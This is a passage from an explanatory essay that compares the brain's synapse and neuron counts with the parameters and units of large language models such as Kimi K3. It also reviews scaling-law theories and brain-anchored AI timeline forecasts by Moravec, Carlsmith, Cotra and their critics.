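But the formula does not show that spare parameters are the reason. Finer approximation or less interference would also let a larger network reach a given loss on less text. Michaud and colleagues say their theory leaves out the greater efficiency of larger networks, because extra parameters in it only add room for skills.

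### Units that different models share

If larger networks can give more concepts a unit of their own, separately trained networks should have more units in common as they grow. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues looked for these shared units, which they call Rosetta Neurons (*Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, 2026). They ran the same roughly 10 million tokens through two language models from different families and compared the activity of every unit in one with every unit in the other. They counted two units as shared if each was the other's closest match. They repeated this with larger pairs of models, up to 30 billion parameters.

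The number of shared units grew in proportion to the total number of units raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. At 0.6, a network with ten times as many units has about four times as many shared ones, so their share of the total falls by about 60%. The same pattern appeared in image models but not in untrained networks, so the matching procedure alone doesn't explain it.

Shared units also became more selective in larger models, while the other units remained unselective. This supports Alexander's expectation that extra neurons reduce mixing, but only for a shrinking share of units. The result is hard to reconcile with Cammarata's 90% figure, though he and Dravid's team measured selectivity differently.

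In one family of models trained on the same text, the shared units of larger models responded more to computer code and mathematics and less to ordinary prose. Size alone had changed what the models represented, as we would expect if larger networks learn rarer skills. One unit was so specific to JavaScript that the researchers used it to pick JavaScript out of a mixed collection of code almost perfectly.

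Dravid and colleagues explain the growth with a model in which a network gives its most important concepts their own units and makes the rest share. The model produces a power law partly because they assumed that the importance of concepts follows one. They also did not test whether the cleaner units are why larger networks perform better, and their method misses any computation spread over many units.

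### Would a brain twice as large take four times as long to train?

The estimate by Gros that a brain of double size would need 60 years of learning instead of 15 has five premises:

1. A larger brain is like a larger network of the same design, with twice as many adjustable connections.
2. Once fully trained, it performs better. In his formula performance is proportional to size, so it performs twice as well.
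3. The compute needed for training grows with the square of size.
4. Learning time grows in step with compute.
5. Performance stays fairly flat for most of training and rises quickly near the end, so a person with the larger brain would be behind other people for the first 40 to 50 years.

The fourth premise fails if the extra synapses work in parallel, in which case the 60 years would be 30. The second premise may overstate the reward. The works Gros cites for his formula are about game-playing programs, whereas doubling the size of a language model lowers its loss by only about 5%.

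The third premise has a more serious problem. Compute grows with the square of size only when developers also give a larger network more text, and the larger network does not need the extra text to match the smaller one. In the table above, the network with 20 billion parameters matches the one with 10 billion after about half as much text. If brains behaved like that, a person with a larger brain would reach an ordinary adult's level early, and further years of learning would take them beyond it.

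The fifth premise doesn't describe how language models usually learn. *Neural Scaling Universality* reports that the loss due to incomplete training falls as 1/time^(1/3), so it falls fastest at the start. An eighth of the way through training, this loss is down to twice its final value. Particular skills can still appear late, as the subtasks did for Michaud and colleagues. But to show that the larger brain would lag, Gros would need evidence that larger networks acquire those skills later than smaller ones.

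Gros does not compare his rule with the learning times of animals, and it fits them poorly across species. The human cortex has about 1,160 times as many neurons as a mouse's. If a human brain takes 15 years to train, a mouse's would take less than six minutes under the square rule. Even under simple proportion it would take less than five days, before the mouse's eyes have opened. The comparison is unfair in one respect, because a mouse has different things to learn and may be born with more of what it needs. But those differences are also why a rule for training one design of network on one kind of text can't be applied to the evolution of brains. Gros acknowledges that energy use may have limited brain size instead.

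### Which mechanisms could work in a brain

All four mechanisms could in principle work in a brain, because none depends on the details of a transformer. Alexander's friend pointed out that many systems with enough adjustable parts can represent complicated functions. However, an animal's experience depends on its lifespan, senses and upbringing, and does not automatically grow with its brain the way a developer's training text grows with a model. The closest case among networks is the one Bahri and colleagues analysed, where the data stay fixed and a larger model brings the loss closer to a floor. A species could lower that floor by living longer, learning more from its parents or inheriting more useful instincts. Evolution may change these things and the brain's wiring while it adds neurons.

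Spare capacity might matter more for animals than for language models, since animals learn from far fewer examples. The theory of spare capacity predicts that animals with more neurons will need fewer trials to learn the same task. The theory of rarer skills predicts that a species with more neurons will have the skills of a similar species with fewer, plus some that are useful less often. This second prediction is hard to check in distantly related species, because a skill that a crow needs every day may be useless to a monkey.

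Superposition gives the most direct answer to Alexander's question, because someone solving a puzzle has to keep several shapes and rules apart. If interference were inversely proportional to the number of neurons, a brain with 150 billion neurons would have a third less of it than one with 100 billion. But the theory for language models depends on width, which has no agreed equivalent in a brain. Dravid and colleagues also note that neuroscientists have long debated whether the brain represents things in single neurons or across populations. Researchers could test the idea by recording from the same brain area in closely related species and checking whether the activity patterns for different objects overlap less in the species with more neurons.

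So far, researchers have only proposed a shared mechanism. None of these works tests one in a brain, and the explanation is unsettled even for networks. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, state that no earlier theory could predict the exponents of any modern language model trained on natural text. Their theory predicts them from two measurable properties of the text, but it covers the effect of adding data, not parameters. In their theory the exponents also depend on the text, whereas Liu and Gore argue that the exponents are nearly the same for all text. Since approximation, rarer skills and superposition can each produce a power law in networks, finding a similar curve among animals would not show that their brains improve for the same reason.

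## How parameters compare with synapses, and how large the gap is

The parameter gap is the number of synapses in the human brain divided by the number of parameters in a given network. The human neocortex has roughly 150 trillion synapses. Kimi K3, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, so its gap is about 54. This ratio is informative only if a parameter does about as much as a synapse. Other defensible ways of counting give gaps from about 2 to more than 3,000.

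### Why people equate them

Mordecki (2026) writes in *Hostages*, an essay on the future of mathematics, that parameters "are often compared to synapses". Zhang (2026) reports in *Moonshot AI releases ‘world’s largest open-source model’ Kimi K3* that a Moonshot representative made the same comparison when Kimi K3 came out.

Comparing parameters with synapses is sound because a synapse and a weight both set how strongly one unit influences another, and learning changes both. They also far outnumber anything else that learning could adjust. With 150 trillion synapses and 16.3 billion neurons, the cortex has an average of about 9,200 synapses per neuron. If learning could also adjust five other properties of each neuron, such as its firing threshold, the number of adjustable values would rise by only about 0.05%.

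Weights correspond only loosely to synapses. Training can switch a weight between positive and negative, whereas the type of the sending neuron normally determines whether a synapse excites or inhibits. Two neurons may also share several synapses, while a single weight is enough to connect two artificial units.

### Dendrites and the complexity of a single neuron

An artificial unit adds up all its weighted inputs in one step. A neuron receives its inputs at thousands of points along its dendrites, and the branches can process them before the results reach the cell body. *Dendritic action potentials and computation in human layer 2/3 cortical neurons* (Gidon, Zolnik and colleagues, 2020) reports recordings from human tissue removed during surgery. Some dendrites responded most strongly to a moderate input and less to a stronger one. In a computer model, this allowed one neuron to respond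 when either of two inputs was active but not when both were. A simple threshold unit can't do this, because if each input alone takes the sum over the threshold, both together will too.

Beniaguev, Segev and London (2021), in *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks*, tried to measure how complex a neuron is. They fed random inputs to a detailed simulation of a large neuron from a rat's cortex, with 1,278 synapses, and trained artificial networks to predict its output millisecond by millisecond. Accurate predictions required a network five to eight layers deep. One that worked well had seven layers of 128 units, or 896 units in all. When the researchers removed NMDA receptors from the simulation, a single hidden layer was enough. These receptors respond to an incoming signal only if the surrounding membrane is already active.

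One cortical neuron is not necessarily as useful as about 900 artificial ones, because something can be hard to imitate without being correspondingly useful. Simulating the physics of every transistor in a pocket calculator, for example, would take far more computation than the sums the calculator does.

The size of the imitating network also depends on its design. In *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023) imitated the same simulated cell with about 8,000 parameters, or about six per synapse, where the earlier network had used millions. They did it by using units whose memory of recent input fades at different rates. If every synapse needed six parameters, Kimi K3's gap would be about 335 instead of 54.

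Even six is probably too many for a comparison of what brains and networks have learned. Many of the 8,000 parameters describe how this type of cell works, which is much the same from one cell to the next. A program that simulated a million of these cells could store that description once. The experiments are therefore better evidence of how much computation a neuron performs than of how much it can learn.

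### Changes over seconds, hours and years

A model's parameters stay fixed after training, but synapses keep changing. A burst of signals can strengthen or weaken a synapse for a fraction of a second or a few seconds. Other changes last for hours, and some involve physical growth and can last for years. Synapses also form and disappear, and a single number can't describe all these changes.

Neural networks have a counterpart to the fastest changes in synapses, but the parameter count leaves it out. As a language model reads, it stores intermediate results for the tokens it has already processed, and these affect how it handles the next one. Moonshot AI's technical summary, *Kimi K3*, lists 93 layers, 69 of which use a mechanism called Kimi Delta Attention. In these layers, the model keeps a table of numbers and updates it with every token, rather like a set of temporary connections. Kimi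 K3 can handle about a million tokens this way. The stored information is lost when a conversation ends unless someone saves it, whereas a person may turn a short-lived memory into a lasting one.

Synapses may not be the only part of the brain that matters. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) lists other candidates, including glia, hormones, direct electrical links between cells, and chemicals that alter the activity of whole groups of neurons. Nobody knows which of these a faithful copy of a brain would need. The uncertainty is smaller if the goal is only to match a brain's abilities, because a machine may be able to do that without copying all of the biology.

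### Weights that work in many places

A synapse connects one pair of cells at one place in the brain, so the brain needs something like 10,000 sets of synapses to recognise the same edge at 10,000 positions in the visual field. An artificial network for images can apply one set of weights at every position, and a language model uses the same weights on every word of a book. By this argument, one parameter could be equivalent to many synapses.

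Parameters are also used more often than synapses. Cortical neurons are often assumed to fire about once a second on average. Mediasat's *MiniMax Unveils M4 AI Model Built for Huawei Chips, Not Nvidia* (2026) describes a benchmark in which Kimi K3.1, an upgrade of Kimi K3, produced 100 tokens per second for each user. At that speed, a weight involved in every token is used 100 times a second for each user. The rate is much higher when the model reads a long prompt, because it processes many tokens in parallel.

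Kimi K3 still leaves most of its weights unused for any given token. Speed can make up for size only up to a point, since a small network can't use knowledge it had no room to store.

### The effect of training

How much each connection contributes also depends on how much data the system has learned from. Mordecki estimates that a person encounters 100 million to a billion words by adulthood, while developers train language models on about 10 trillion tokens. An adult therefore has at least 150,000 neocortical synapses for every word encountered. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and was trained on 33 trillion tokens, according to Thompson's (2026) table of language models. That is about 20 tokens for every parameter.

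If synapses behaved like a transformer's parameters, most of them would be wasted. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, a network with 150 trillion parameters trained on a billion tokens would predict text about as well as one with 45 million parameters trained on 33 trillion tokens. This applies the formula far outside the range of the experiments it is based on, but people clearly use language much better than a network with 45 million parameters.

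So synapses do not follow the formula, at least if words are the only training data. People also learn from sight, sound, touch and the results of their own actions, and they are born with a brain that evolution has already shaped. Brains may also learn more from each example. Any of these could explain the difference, and nobody can use the formula to convert synapses into parameters without knowing how much each factor contributes.

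### The gap in connections

The figure of 150 trillion comes from Danish researchers who applied stereology to sampled slices. Tang, Nyengaard and colleagues (2001), in *Total regional and global number of synapses in the human brain neocortex*, estimated an average of 164 trillion in five young men. Pakkenberg, Pelvig and colleagues (2003), in *Aging and the human neocortex*, gave the rounder figure of 150 trillion. The steps for Kimi K3 are:

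- with 150 trillion synapses: 150 trillion ÷ 2.8 trillion = 54
- with 164 trillion synapses: 164 trillion ÷ 2.8 trillion = 59
- with 100 trillion synapses: 100 trillion ÷ 2.8 trillion = 36
- with 1,000 trillion synapses: 1,000 trillion ÷ 2.8 trillion = 357

The last two are the ends of a common range for the whole brain, 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵, which Mordecki also uses. His November 2026 essay puts the largest networks at 10¹¹ to 10¹² parameters, which was already out of date. Those figures would make the gap a factor of 100 to 10,000.

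The table shows the gap for models of different ages, assuming 150 trillion synapses throughout. A developer's published figure is much better evidence of a model's parameter count than an outsider's inference from its price, speed or knowledge of obscure facts.

| Model | Total parameters | Basis for the size | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | 1.5 billion | Disclosed by OpenAI | 100,000 |
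| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | Disclosed by OpenAI | 857 |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 1.8 trillion | Reported, unofficial | 83 |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 3 trillion | Disclosed by Elon Musk | 50 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (2026) | 1.6 trillion | Disclosed by DeepSeek | 94 |
| Kimi K3 (2026) | 2.8 trillion | Disclosed by Moonshot AI | 54 |
| MiniMax M4 (2026) | 2.74 trillion | Disclosed by MiniMax | 55 |
| GPT-5 (2025) | about 3 trillion | Inferred by Thompson | about 50 (25–100) |
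| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | about 5 trillion | Inferred by Thompson | about 30 (15–60) |
| GPT-5.5 (2026) | about 4.7 trillion | Inferred by Bojie Li | about 32 (10–100) |

The ranges for Thompson's figures assume that the true size is between half and double his estimate, the widest margin he gives. The range for GPT-5.5 comes from Li's 90% interval. All three ranges include a gap of 50, so the evidence does not show that any of these closed models is larger than Kimi K3.

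Thompson's main evidence for his method is that he estimated 3 trillion parameters for Grok 3 and Grok 4 before Musk disclosed that figure in November 2025. This is encouraging, but both models share the same base, so they count as one correct estimate. Thompson also notes that his figure for Claude Opus 4.6 is close to the 5.3 trillion in the first version of Li's study. That agreement means little, because Li later changed the scoring method and his estimate for GPT-5.5 fell by half.

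### Larger models since July 2026

No model with a disclosed size larger than Kimi K3's seems to have come out between July and early December 2026. Before Kimi K3, the largest Chinese models had 1.6 trillion parameters, according to Reuters' *China's Moonshot launches world's largest open AI model, nears US rivals* (2026). Kimi K3.1 Pro followed in October, and Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* also puts it at about 2.8 trillion. ANI's *Chinas Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro* calls it a 3-trillion-parameter model, but that figure seems to come from Moonshot's rounded description, "3T-class". The Chinese company MiniMax unveiled M4, which is slightly smaller than Kimi K3, on December 3.

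A model can improve without narrowing the gap between its parameter count and the brain's synapse count. Moonshot made Kimi K3.1 Pro by using much more computing power on post-training, and the score on the company's own test of long programming tasks rose from about 56% to 61%.

The largest disclosed size is 6 trillion parameters, for Grok 5, a model that nobody outside its developer can use. Musk gave that figure in the same statement as the size of Grok 4, and it would reduce the gap to a factor of 25. The design may have changed since then. A year later, on 10 November 2026, he was still describing Grok 5 as two or three months from beating a rival model, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026).

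Successive versions of Grok have not grown steadily either. Free Press Journal's *Grok 4.5 Enters Private Beta At SpaceX & Tesla* reports that Grok 4.5's base model has 1.5 trillion parameters, half as many as Grok 4's. Its gap with the brain is 100-fold, so by this measure it is further from the brain than Grok 4.

### Counting only the cortex, or the whole brain

The 150 trillion synapses are all in the neocortex. Adding the rest of the brain increases the number of neurons about fivefold, but it probably changes the number of synapses very little, because most of the extra neurons are tiny granule cells in the cerebellum. A granule cell receives only about four or five inputs. A rough count goes as follows:

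1. About 69 billion granule cells with five inputs each have 0.35 trillion synapses.
2. About 15 million Purkinje cells, the large neurons that receive signals from the granule cells, have 100,000 to 200,000 synapses each. That adds 1.5 to 3 trillion.
3. The remaining parts of the brain have about 0.7 billion neurons. With 10,000 synapses each, they would add 7 trillion.

The total for the whole brain is then about 160 trillion synapses, and Kimi K3's gap rises from 54 to 57. The count leaves out some smaller types of cell, but each of those cells would need a very large number of synapses to change the result much.

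This also casts doubt on both ends of the usual range. The low end, 100 trillion synapses, is less than the estimate for the neocortex alone. The high end, close to 1,000 trillion, assumes that all 86 billion neurons have about 10,000 synapses each, which gives a granule cell as many as a large cortical neuron. A 357-fold gap is therefore much less plausible than a gap of 50- to 60-fold.

On the same rough figures, the human cerebellum has about 2 to 3 trillion synapses, nearly the same as Kimi K3's parameter count. The two do very different things, and we can't infer what either can do from its number of connections.

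A fair comparison should include more than the parts of the cortex that specialise in language, even though Kimi K3 is mainly a language model. To understand a sentence about a bridge, a person also uses what they know about bridges, and much of that knowledge depends on other areas. Kimi K3 also uses its parameters to write programs and interpret images, so the comparison should include the brain areas that people use for those tasks. If the language areas make up 6% of the cortex, they have about 9 trillion synapses, and counting only those would reduce the gap to a factor of about 3.

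### Counting only active parameters

Kimi K3 is a mixture-of-experts model, so it uses only some of its parameters for each token. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* gives more precise counts of 2.78 trillion total and 104.2 billion active parameters. Counting only active parameters makes the gap much larger:

| Model | Active parameters | Gap by total parameters | Gap by active parameters |
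|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 857 | 857 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49 billion | 94 | 3,061 |
| Kimi K3 | 104 billion | 54 | 1,442 |
| MiniMax M4 | 66 billion | 55 | 2,273 |

GPT-3 used all its parameters for every token. Measured by active parameters, it was closer to the brain in 2020 than any of the three newer models was in 2026, although they are far more capable. Active parameters alone are therefore a poor measure of progress.

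The calculation is also unfair, because it compares the active part of a network with every synapse in the neocortex. Most neurons are silent at any given moment. A better comparison counts how often connections are used in a second:

- If each cortical neuron fires once a second, each synapse receives about one signal a second. The neocortex then uses its connections 150 trillion times a second.
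- At 100 tokens per second, Kimi K3's 104 billion active parameters do 10.4 trillion multiplications a second for one user.
- The gap is 150 ÷ 10.4, or about 14.

The firing rate is uncertain. In *The Cost of Cortical Computation*, Lennie (2003) estimated from the cortex's energy supply that its neurons can fire only 0.16 times a second on average, which would reduce the gap to a factor of about 2. A computer serving 15 users at once would use its weights more often in total than the neocortex uses its synapses, even at the higher firing rate, but serving more users does not improve the model's answer to any of them.

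Whether to compare synapses with total or active parameters should depend on the question. Total parameters are the natural match for all the synapses in which a person could have stored something. Active parameters are the better starting point for comparing how much processing each system does in a given time, but that comparison also has to include the speed of both systems.

### The gap in units

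Neuron counts are the usual evidence about animals, so it seems natural to compare neurons with artificial units. GPT-3 had 96 layers, each with 49,152 hidden units in its feed-forward part, for a total of about 4.7 million. The human cortex has 16.3 billion neurons, about 3,450 times as many.

Nearly all of Kimi K3's hidden units are in its experts. Apart from one ordinary layer, which hardly affects the total, the model has:

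- 92 layers with experts
- 896 experts in each of these layers, plus 2 shared ones that the model always uses
- 3,072 hidden units in each expert

The total is 92 × 898 × 3,072, or about 254 million units, so the human cortex has about 64 times as many neurons. For each token, the model uses 16 of the 896 experts plus the 2 shared ones. That is 92 × 18 × 3,072, or about 5.1 million units, slightly more than GPT-3 had. The cortex has about 3,200 times as many neurons as the model has units in use for each token.

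Kimi K3's gap is similar whether measured by total units (64-fold) or total parameters (54-fold), because its units have about as many connections as cortical neurons do. It has 2.8 trillion parameters and 254 million units, or about 11,000 parameters per unit, compared with 9,200 synapses per cortical neuron. This looks like a coincidence, since GPT-3 had about 37,000 parameters per unit and engineers choose the width of an expert for reasons unrelated to neurons.

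The number of units is a weak guide to what a network can do. In OpenAI's early experiments, a network with 48 narrow layers had about three times as many hidden units as one with 6 wide layers, but nearly the same loss. The count also leaves out the attention layers, which contain no units of this simple kind but perform much of the network's computation.

If one cortical neuron counted as 896 artificial units, the gap for Kimi K3 would grow from a factor of 64 to about 57,000. This assumes that the size of the first network to imitate a neuron successfully is the right conversion between the two. A later imitation used 8,000 parameters, so such conversions can change quickly.

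### The gap in stored information

Counting bits avoids assuming that one synapse equals one parameter. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, and something with *n* distinguishable states can store log₂ *n* bits.

Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, estimated how many states a synapse has. They used electron microscope images to reconstruct a tiny block of a rat's hippocampus, a part of the brain that is important for memory. In a few cases, one axon had formed two synapses on the same dendrite. Both would have had nearly the same history of signals, so any difference in their sizes indicates how imprecisely the brain sets synapse size. The largest synapses in the block had about 60 times the volume of the smallest, and the differences within pairs were so small that at least 26 distinguishable sizes fit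 in that range. A synapse with 26 possible sizes can store about 4.7 bits (log₂ 26).

Networks have to be measured differently, by training them on known data and measuring how much they store. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained networks on invented biographies and tested how many of the facts they could recall. The networks stored about 2 bits per parameter after about 1,000 exposures to each fact, but only about 1 bit after 100 exposures. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Do Language Models Memorize?*, trained networks on random strings, which contain no patterns to learn, and found a limit of about 3.6 bits per parameter.

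These figures give the following totals:

| | Connections | Bits each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human neocortex | 150 trillion | 4.7 | 705 trillion bits (88 terabytes) |
| Kimi K3, lower figure | 2.8 trillion | 2 | 5.6 trillion bits (0.7 terabytes) |
| Kimi K3, higher figure | 2.8 trillion | 3.6 | 10.1 trillion bits (1.3 terabytes) |

The gap is therefore between 70 and 126, somewhat larger than the gap in connections.

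The 4.7 bits may not apply to the human neocortex. In *Long-term potentiation expands information content of hippocampal dentate gyrus synapses* (2018), Bromer, Bartol and colleagues repeated the analysis in another part of the rat hippocampus and found only 2.7 bits, which rose to 3.7 after they stimulated the synapses strongly. With 2.7 bits, the gap for Kimi K3 would be between 40 and 72. The method also estimates a synapse's strength from its size. Zanichelli and colleagues note that electron microscopy captures very little about a synapse's receptors, which also affect its strength.

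But the brain can also store information in the choice of which neurons to connect, as Chklovskii, Mel and Svoboda (2004) discuss in *Cortical rewiring and information storage*. An axon passes close enough to many dendrites to form synapses with them, but it connects to only some. If it did so in a fifth of the possible places, the pattern of connections could hold up to 3.6 bits for each existing synapse. The actual amount may be lower, because much of the wiring may be random or fixed by genes. Adding the full 3.6 bits to the 4.7 bits would raise the gap to between 124 and 222.

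A more basic problem is that the two sets of measurements describe different things. The 26 sizes indicate how precisely a synapse can store a value, whereas the figures of 2 and 3.6 bits are how much researchers could recover from trained networks. GPT-3's weights were typically stored as 16-bit numbers, but nobody recovers 16 bits of knowledge from each weight. Kimi K3 stores its weights in a format that takes about 4.25 bits per weight. If we compare storage precision for both, a Kimi K3 weight and a synapse are nearly equal, and the gap is a factor of about 59.

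Comparing the information recoverable from parameters and from synapses is harder, because nobody has measured it for synapses. One theoretical reference point comes from Cover (1965), who proved in *Geometrical and Statistical Properties of Systems of Linear Inequalities* that a threshold unit with *N* adjustable inputs can learn the right answers to about 2*N* random yes-or-no questions. That is 2 bits per connection, no matter how precisely each one is set. If cortical neurons had the same limit, the gap would be between 30 and 54.

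All these figures concern capacity, and people may use very little of theirs for facts. In *How Much Do People Remember?*, Landauer (1986) used memory experiments to estimate how quickly people take in and forget words, pictures and other material. He concluded that an adult retains about a billion bits, or 125 megabytes. At 2 bits per parameter, Kimi K3 has room for about 5,600 times as much. Landauer's estimate leaves out most of what it takes to walk, recognise a voice or catch a ball, which could occupy a large share of the synapses. But a model like Kimi K3 may already hold more factual knowledge than a person, despite having fewer parameters than a brain has synapses.

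## Forecasts based on the size of the brain

Forecasters use measurements of the brain to estimate how much computation matching it would take, then work out when developers will be able to afford that much. In *When Will Computer Hardware Match the Human Brain?* (1998), the roboticist Hans Moravec started from the retina, the light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye, because computer programs could already do similar work. He scaled the computation those programs needed up to the whole brain and got about 100 trillion instructions a second. He expected cheap machines of that power in the 2020s, based on the trend in prices.

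The hardware arrived roughly when Moravec had predicted. Carlsmith (2020) reports in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* that by 2020 a chip that could do about 100 trillion operations a second cost around $10,000. But there was no program as capable as a person to run on it. Moravec knew that software mattered too, but he thought computing power determined how fast AI would progress.

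A neural network's software comes from training, which takes far more computation than running the finished network. Carlsmith gives the example of an image classifier that takes about 10 billion operations to label a picture and took a billion times as many to train. Later forecasters therefore asked when developers would be able to afford the training.

### How much computation matches a brain

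Carlsmith investigated the question for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk. He measured computation in operations per second, where an operation is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division.

The method Carlsmith trusted most starts from the synapses. If the brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ of them and each receives 0.1 to 2 signals a second, the brain handles between 10¹³ and 2 × 10¹⁵ signals a second. Allowing 1 to 100 operations to reproduce the effect of each signal gives a range of roughly 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second, which he found plausible. He checked it against two other methods. One scales up from parts of the brain that programs can already imitate, as Moravec had done, and the other uses the brain's energy supply to set an upper limit on its computation.

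Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ operations a second is more likely than not to be enough, and he put the probability that a computer would need more than 10²¹ at less than 10%. This does not mean that 10¹⁵ is necessary, because a better design might do the same tasks with less. He also assumed that the computer had the right software and plenty of memory, and he warned that the software might be very hard to create.

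### Cotra's calculation

His colleague Ajeya Cotra used this estimate to forecast when someone could train a "transformative" model, one that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, considered six ways of getting from biology to an amount of training compute. She gave the most weight to three that share the same steps:

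1. **Speed of the brain.** She took 10¹⁵ operations a second as her central estimate.
2. **Speed of the model.** She raised this to 10¹⁶, because the network designs of 2020 seemed less efficient than the brain.
3. **Number of parameters.** Networks typically do 1 to 100 operations per parameter each time they process an input. To keep up with human speech and reactions, Cotra expected a model to process 0.1 to 10 inputs a second. That gives 0.1 to 1,000 operations per parameter per second. She chose a value of about 30, so the model would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, or 300 trillion.
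4. **Amount of training data.** From scaling laws, she estimated that a model with *P* parameters needs about 1,700 × *P*^0.8 examples. For 300 trillion parameters this is about 6.5 × 10¹⁴ examples, or roughly two per parameter.
5. **Training compute.** She multiplied the operations per second by the number of examples and by the length of each example in seconds.

Cotra calls the length of an example the effective horizon. It is how much experience it takes to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse, and she measures it in subjective seconds. A subjective second is the time a model takes to process what a person processes in one second, which is about three or four words of text.

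Cotra considered the horizon her largest source of uncertainty. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback immediately. But she thought a transformative model would need to learn new skills as efficiently as people do, and evolution had shaped that ability over generations lasting months or years. It might also take months or years to tell which of two models learns more efficiently.

She also saw ways to shorten the horizon. A human supervisor can reward a step that is likely to help later, much as parents praise children for doing homework. Developers can build long chains of reasoning from short steps trained separately.

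The table compares Cotra's medians with the results of putting single values into the formula. The two differ because she combined whole probability distributions.

| Horizon | Typical length | Operations, from single values | Cotra's median | Her weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 32 seconds | 2 × 10³² | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Medium | 8.8 hours | 2 × 10³⁵ | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long | 1 year | 2 × 10³⁸ | 10³⁸ | 15% |

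Her other three anchors start from different biological quantities:

- **A human lifetime (weight 5%).** A brain doing 10¹⁵ operations a second for a billion seconds, or about 32 years, does 10²⁴ in total. Cotra thought this far too low, because developers had already trained a game-playing program with a tenth as much. After adjustments, her median was 10²⁸.
- **The genome (10%).** This model runs as fast as the others but has only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 750 million. Each training example lasts for years. The median was 3 × 10³³.
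- **Evolution (10%).** Cotra estimated the computation done by every animal nervous system over a billion years. She assumed that the average ancestor was about as complex as a nematode worm, and that 10²¹ such animals were alive at any time. The median was 10⁴¹.

She kept the remaining 10% for the possibility that none of these amounts would be enough.

### From compute to a date

All these figures are based on 2020 methods. To estimate when a developer could afford that much compute, Cotra projected three trends, which Epoch AI summarised in 2022. Better algorithms would halve the compute needed for a given result every two to three years. The price of compute would halve about every two and a half years. After 2025, spending on the largest training run would double every two years until it reached 1% of the output of the world's largest economy.

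Combining these trends with the six anchors gave an 8% chance of a transformative model before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median year was 2052.

An error in the brain estimate counts twice in the three main calculations. If the brain does ten times as many operations per second as Cotra assumed, the model must do ten times as many too. It also gets ten times as many parameters, so it needs 10^0.8, or 6.3, times as many examples. Training compute therefore rises 63-fold.

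Under Cotra's assumptions for the years after 2025, the compute available to a developer, adjusted for better algorithms, grows about 2.5-fold a year. The table shows how long that growth would take to make up for an underestimate of the brain. The last column uses a rate of 10.7-fold a year, which is closer to the actual growth since 2020.

| Brain underestimated by a factor of | Extra training compute | Delay at 2.5-fold growth | Delay at 10.7-fold growth |
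|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 63 times | 4.5 years | 1.7 years |
| 100 | 4,000 times | 9 years | 3.5 years |
| 1 million | 60 billion times | 27 years | 10.5 years |

Carlsmith's plausible range extends a factor of 100 on either side of 10¹⁵, which at Cotra's rate moves the date by about nine years in each direction. The cap on spending would lengthen the longer delays. The lifetime and genome anchors are less sensitive because they rise only in proportion to the brain estimate, and the evolution anchor hardly depends on the human brain.

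### Does a different design need as much?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, rejected forecasts based on the size of the brain in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works* (2021). He argued that brains and computer programs use resources so differently that the amount a brain uses is little help in estimating the amount a program needs. For example, the brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would forecast human-level AI for the year when engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts.

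Yudkowsky also expected someone to find a new approach that would make the calculation irrelevant. If existing methods would succeed only in the 2050s, many researchers would look for better ones in the meantime. He therefore expected human-level AI sooner than Cotra did.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped found Open Philanthropy, accepted many of the criticisms but defended the method in his reply, *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. In its summary, Epoch AI similarly treats the year when training one enormous model with known methods becomes affordable as a soft upper limit on when transformative AI will arrive. That approach is brute force, and a cleverer one could only bring the date forward.

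This is a good answer to the claim that the forecast is useless, but it means dropping the idea that AI must reach the size of a brain. It also works only if the calculated amount of compute is enough. Cotra relied largely on judgement when she gave an 80% probability that her long-horizon estimate, or a lower one, would be enough. Averaging six anchors doesn't remove that problem, because an average of poor guesses can still be far from the truth.

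### Was the brain estimate too low?

Other critics accepted the comparison but thought that Carlsmith and Cotra had underestimated the brain's computation. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) put it at 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second, at least 100,000 times Cotra's figure. They gave two main reasons. First, they thought that a synapse must do more than a single parameter, since otherwise it would not need the hundreds of proteins it contains. They also cited the finding that it took an artificial network of nearly 1,000 units to imitate the simulated rat neuron. Second, they objected to counting only the signals that neurons send. They argued that a neuron that could fire 100 times a second but fires once is still processing its inputs the rest of the time, so they raised the estimate about 100-fold.

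The second reason is a valid criticism of counting signals, but it doesn't show that a computer has to repeat all that work, because a program can skip a connection that has received no signal. The first reason is even weaker, because a later network imitated the same neuron with only about 8,000 parameters.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders calculated that a system that did as much computation as they estimated the brain does would cost about $1 million an hour to run at 2023 prices. They put the chance of getting the cost below $25 an hour by 2043 at 16%, assuming someone had already invented the algorithms. They multiplied this by the probabilities of nine other steps, including cheap robots and the absence of a major war, to get a 0.4% chance of transformative AGI by 2043.

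They were more optimistic than Cotra about training, however. They considered her lifetime anchor likely to be right, because people become competent after a single lifetime of experience. At their estimate of the brain's speed, a billion seconds of experience would take between 10²⁹ and 10³⁰ operations, which is less than Cotra's median for even the short horizon. The amount of experience a system needs can therefore matter more than the brain's speed.

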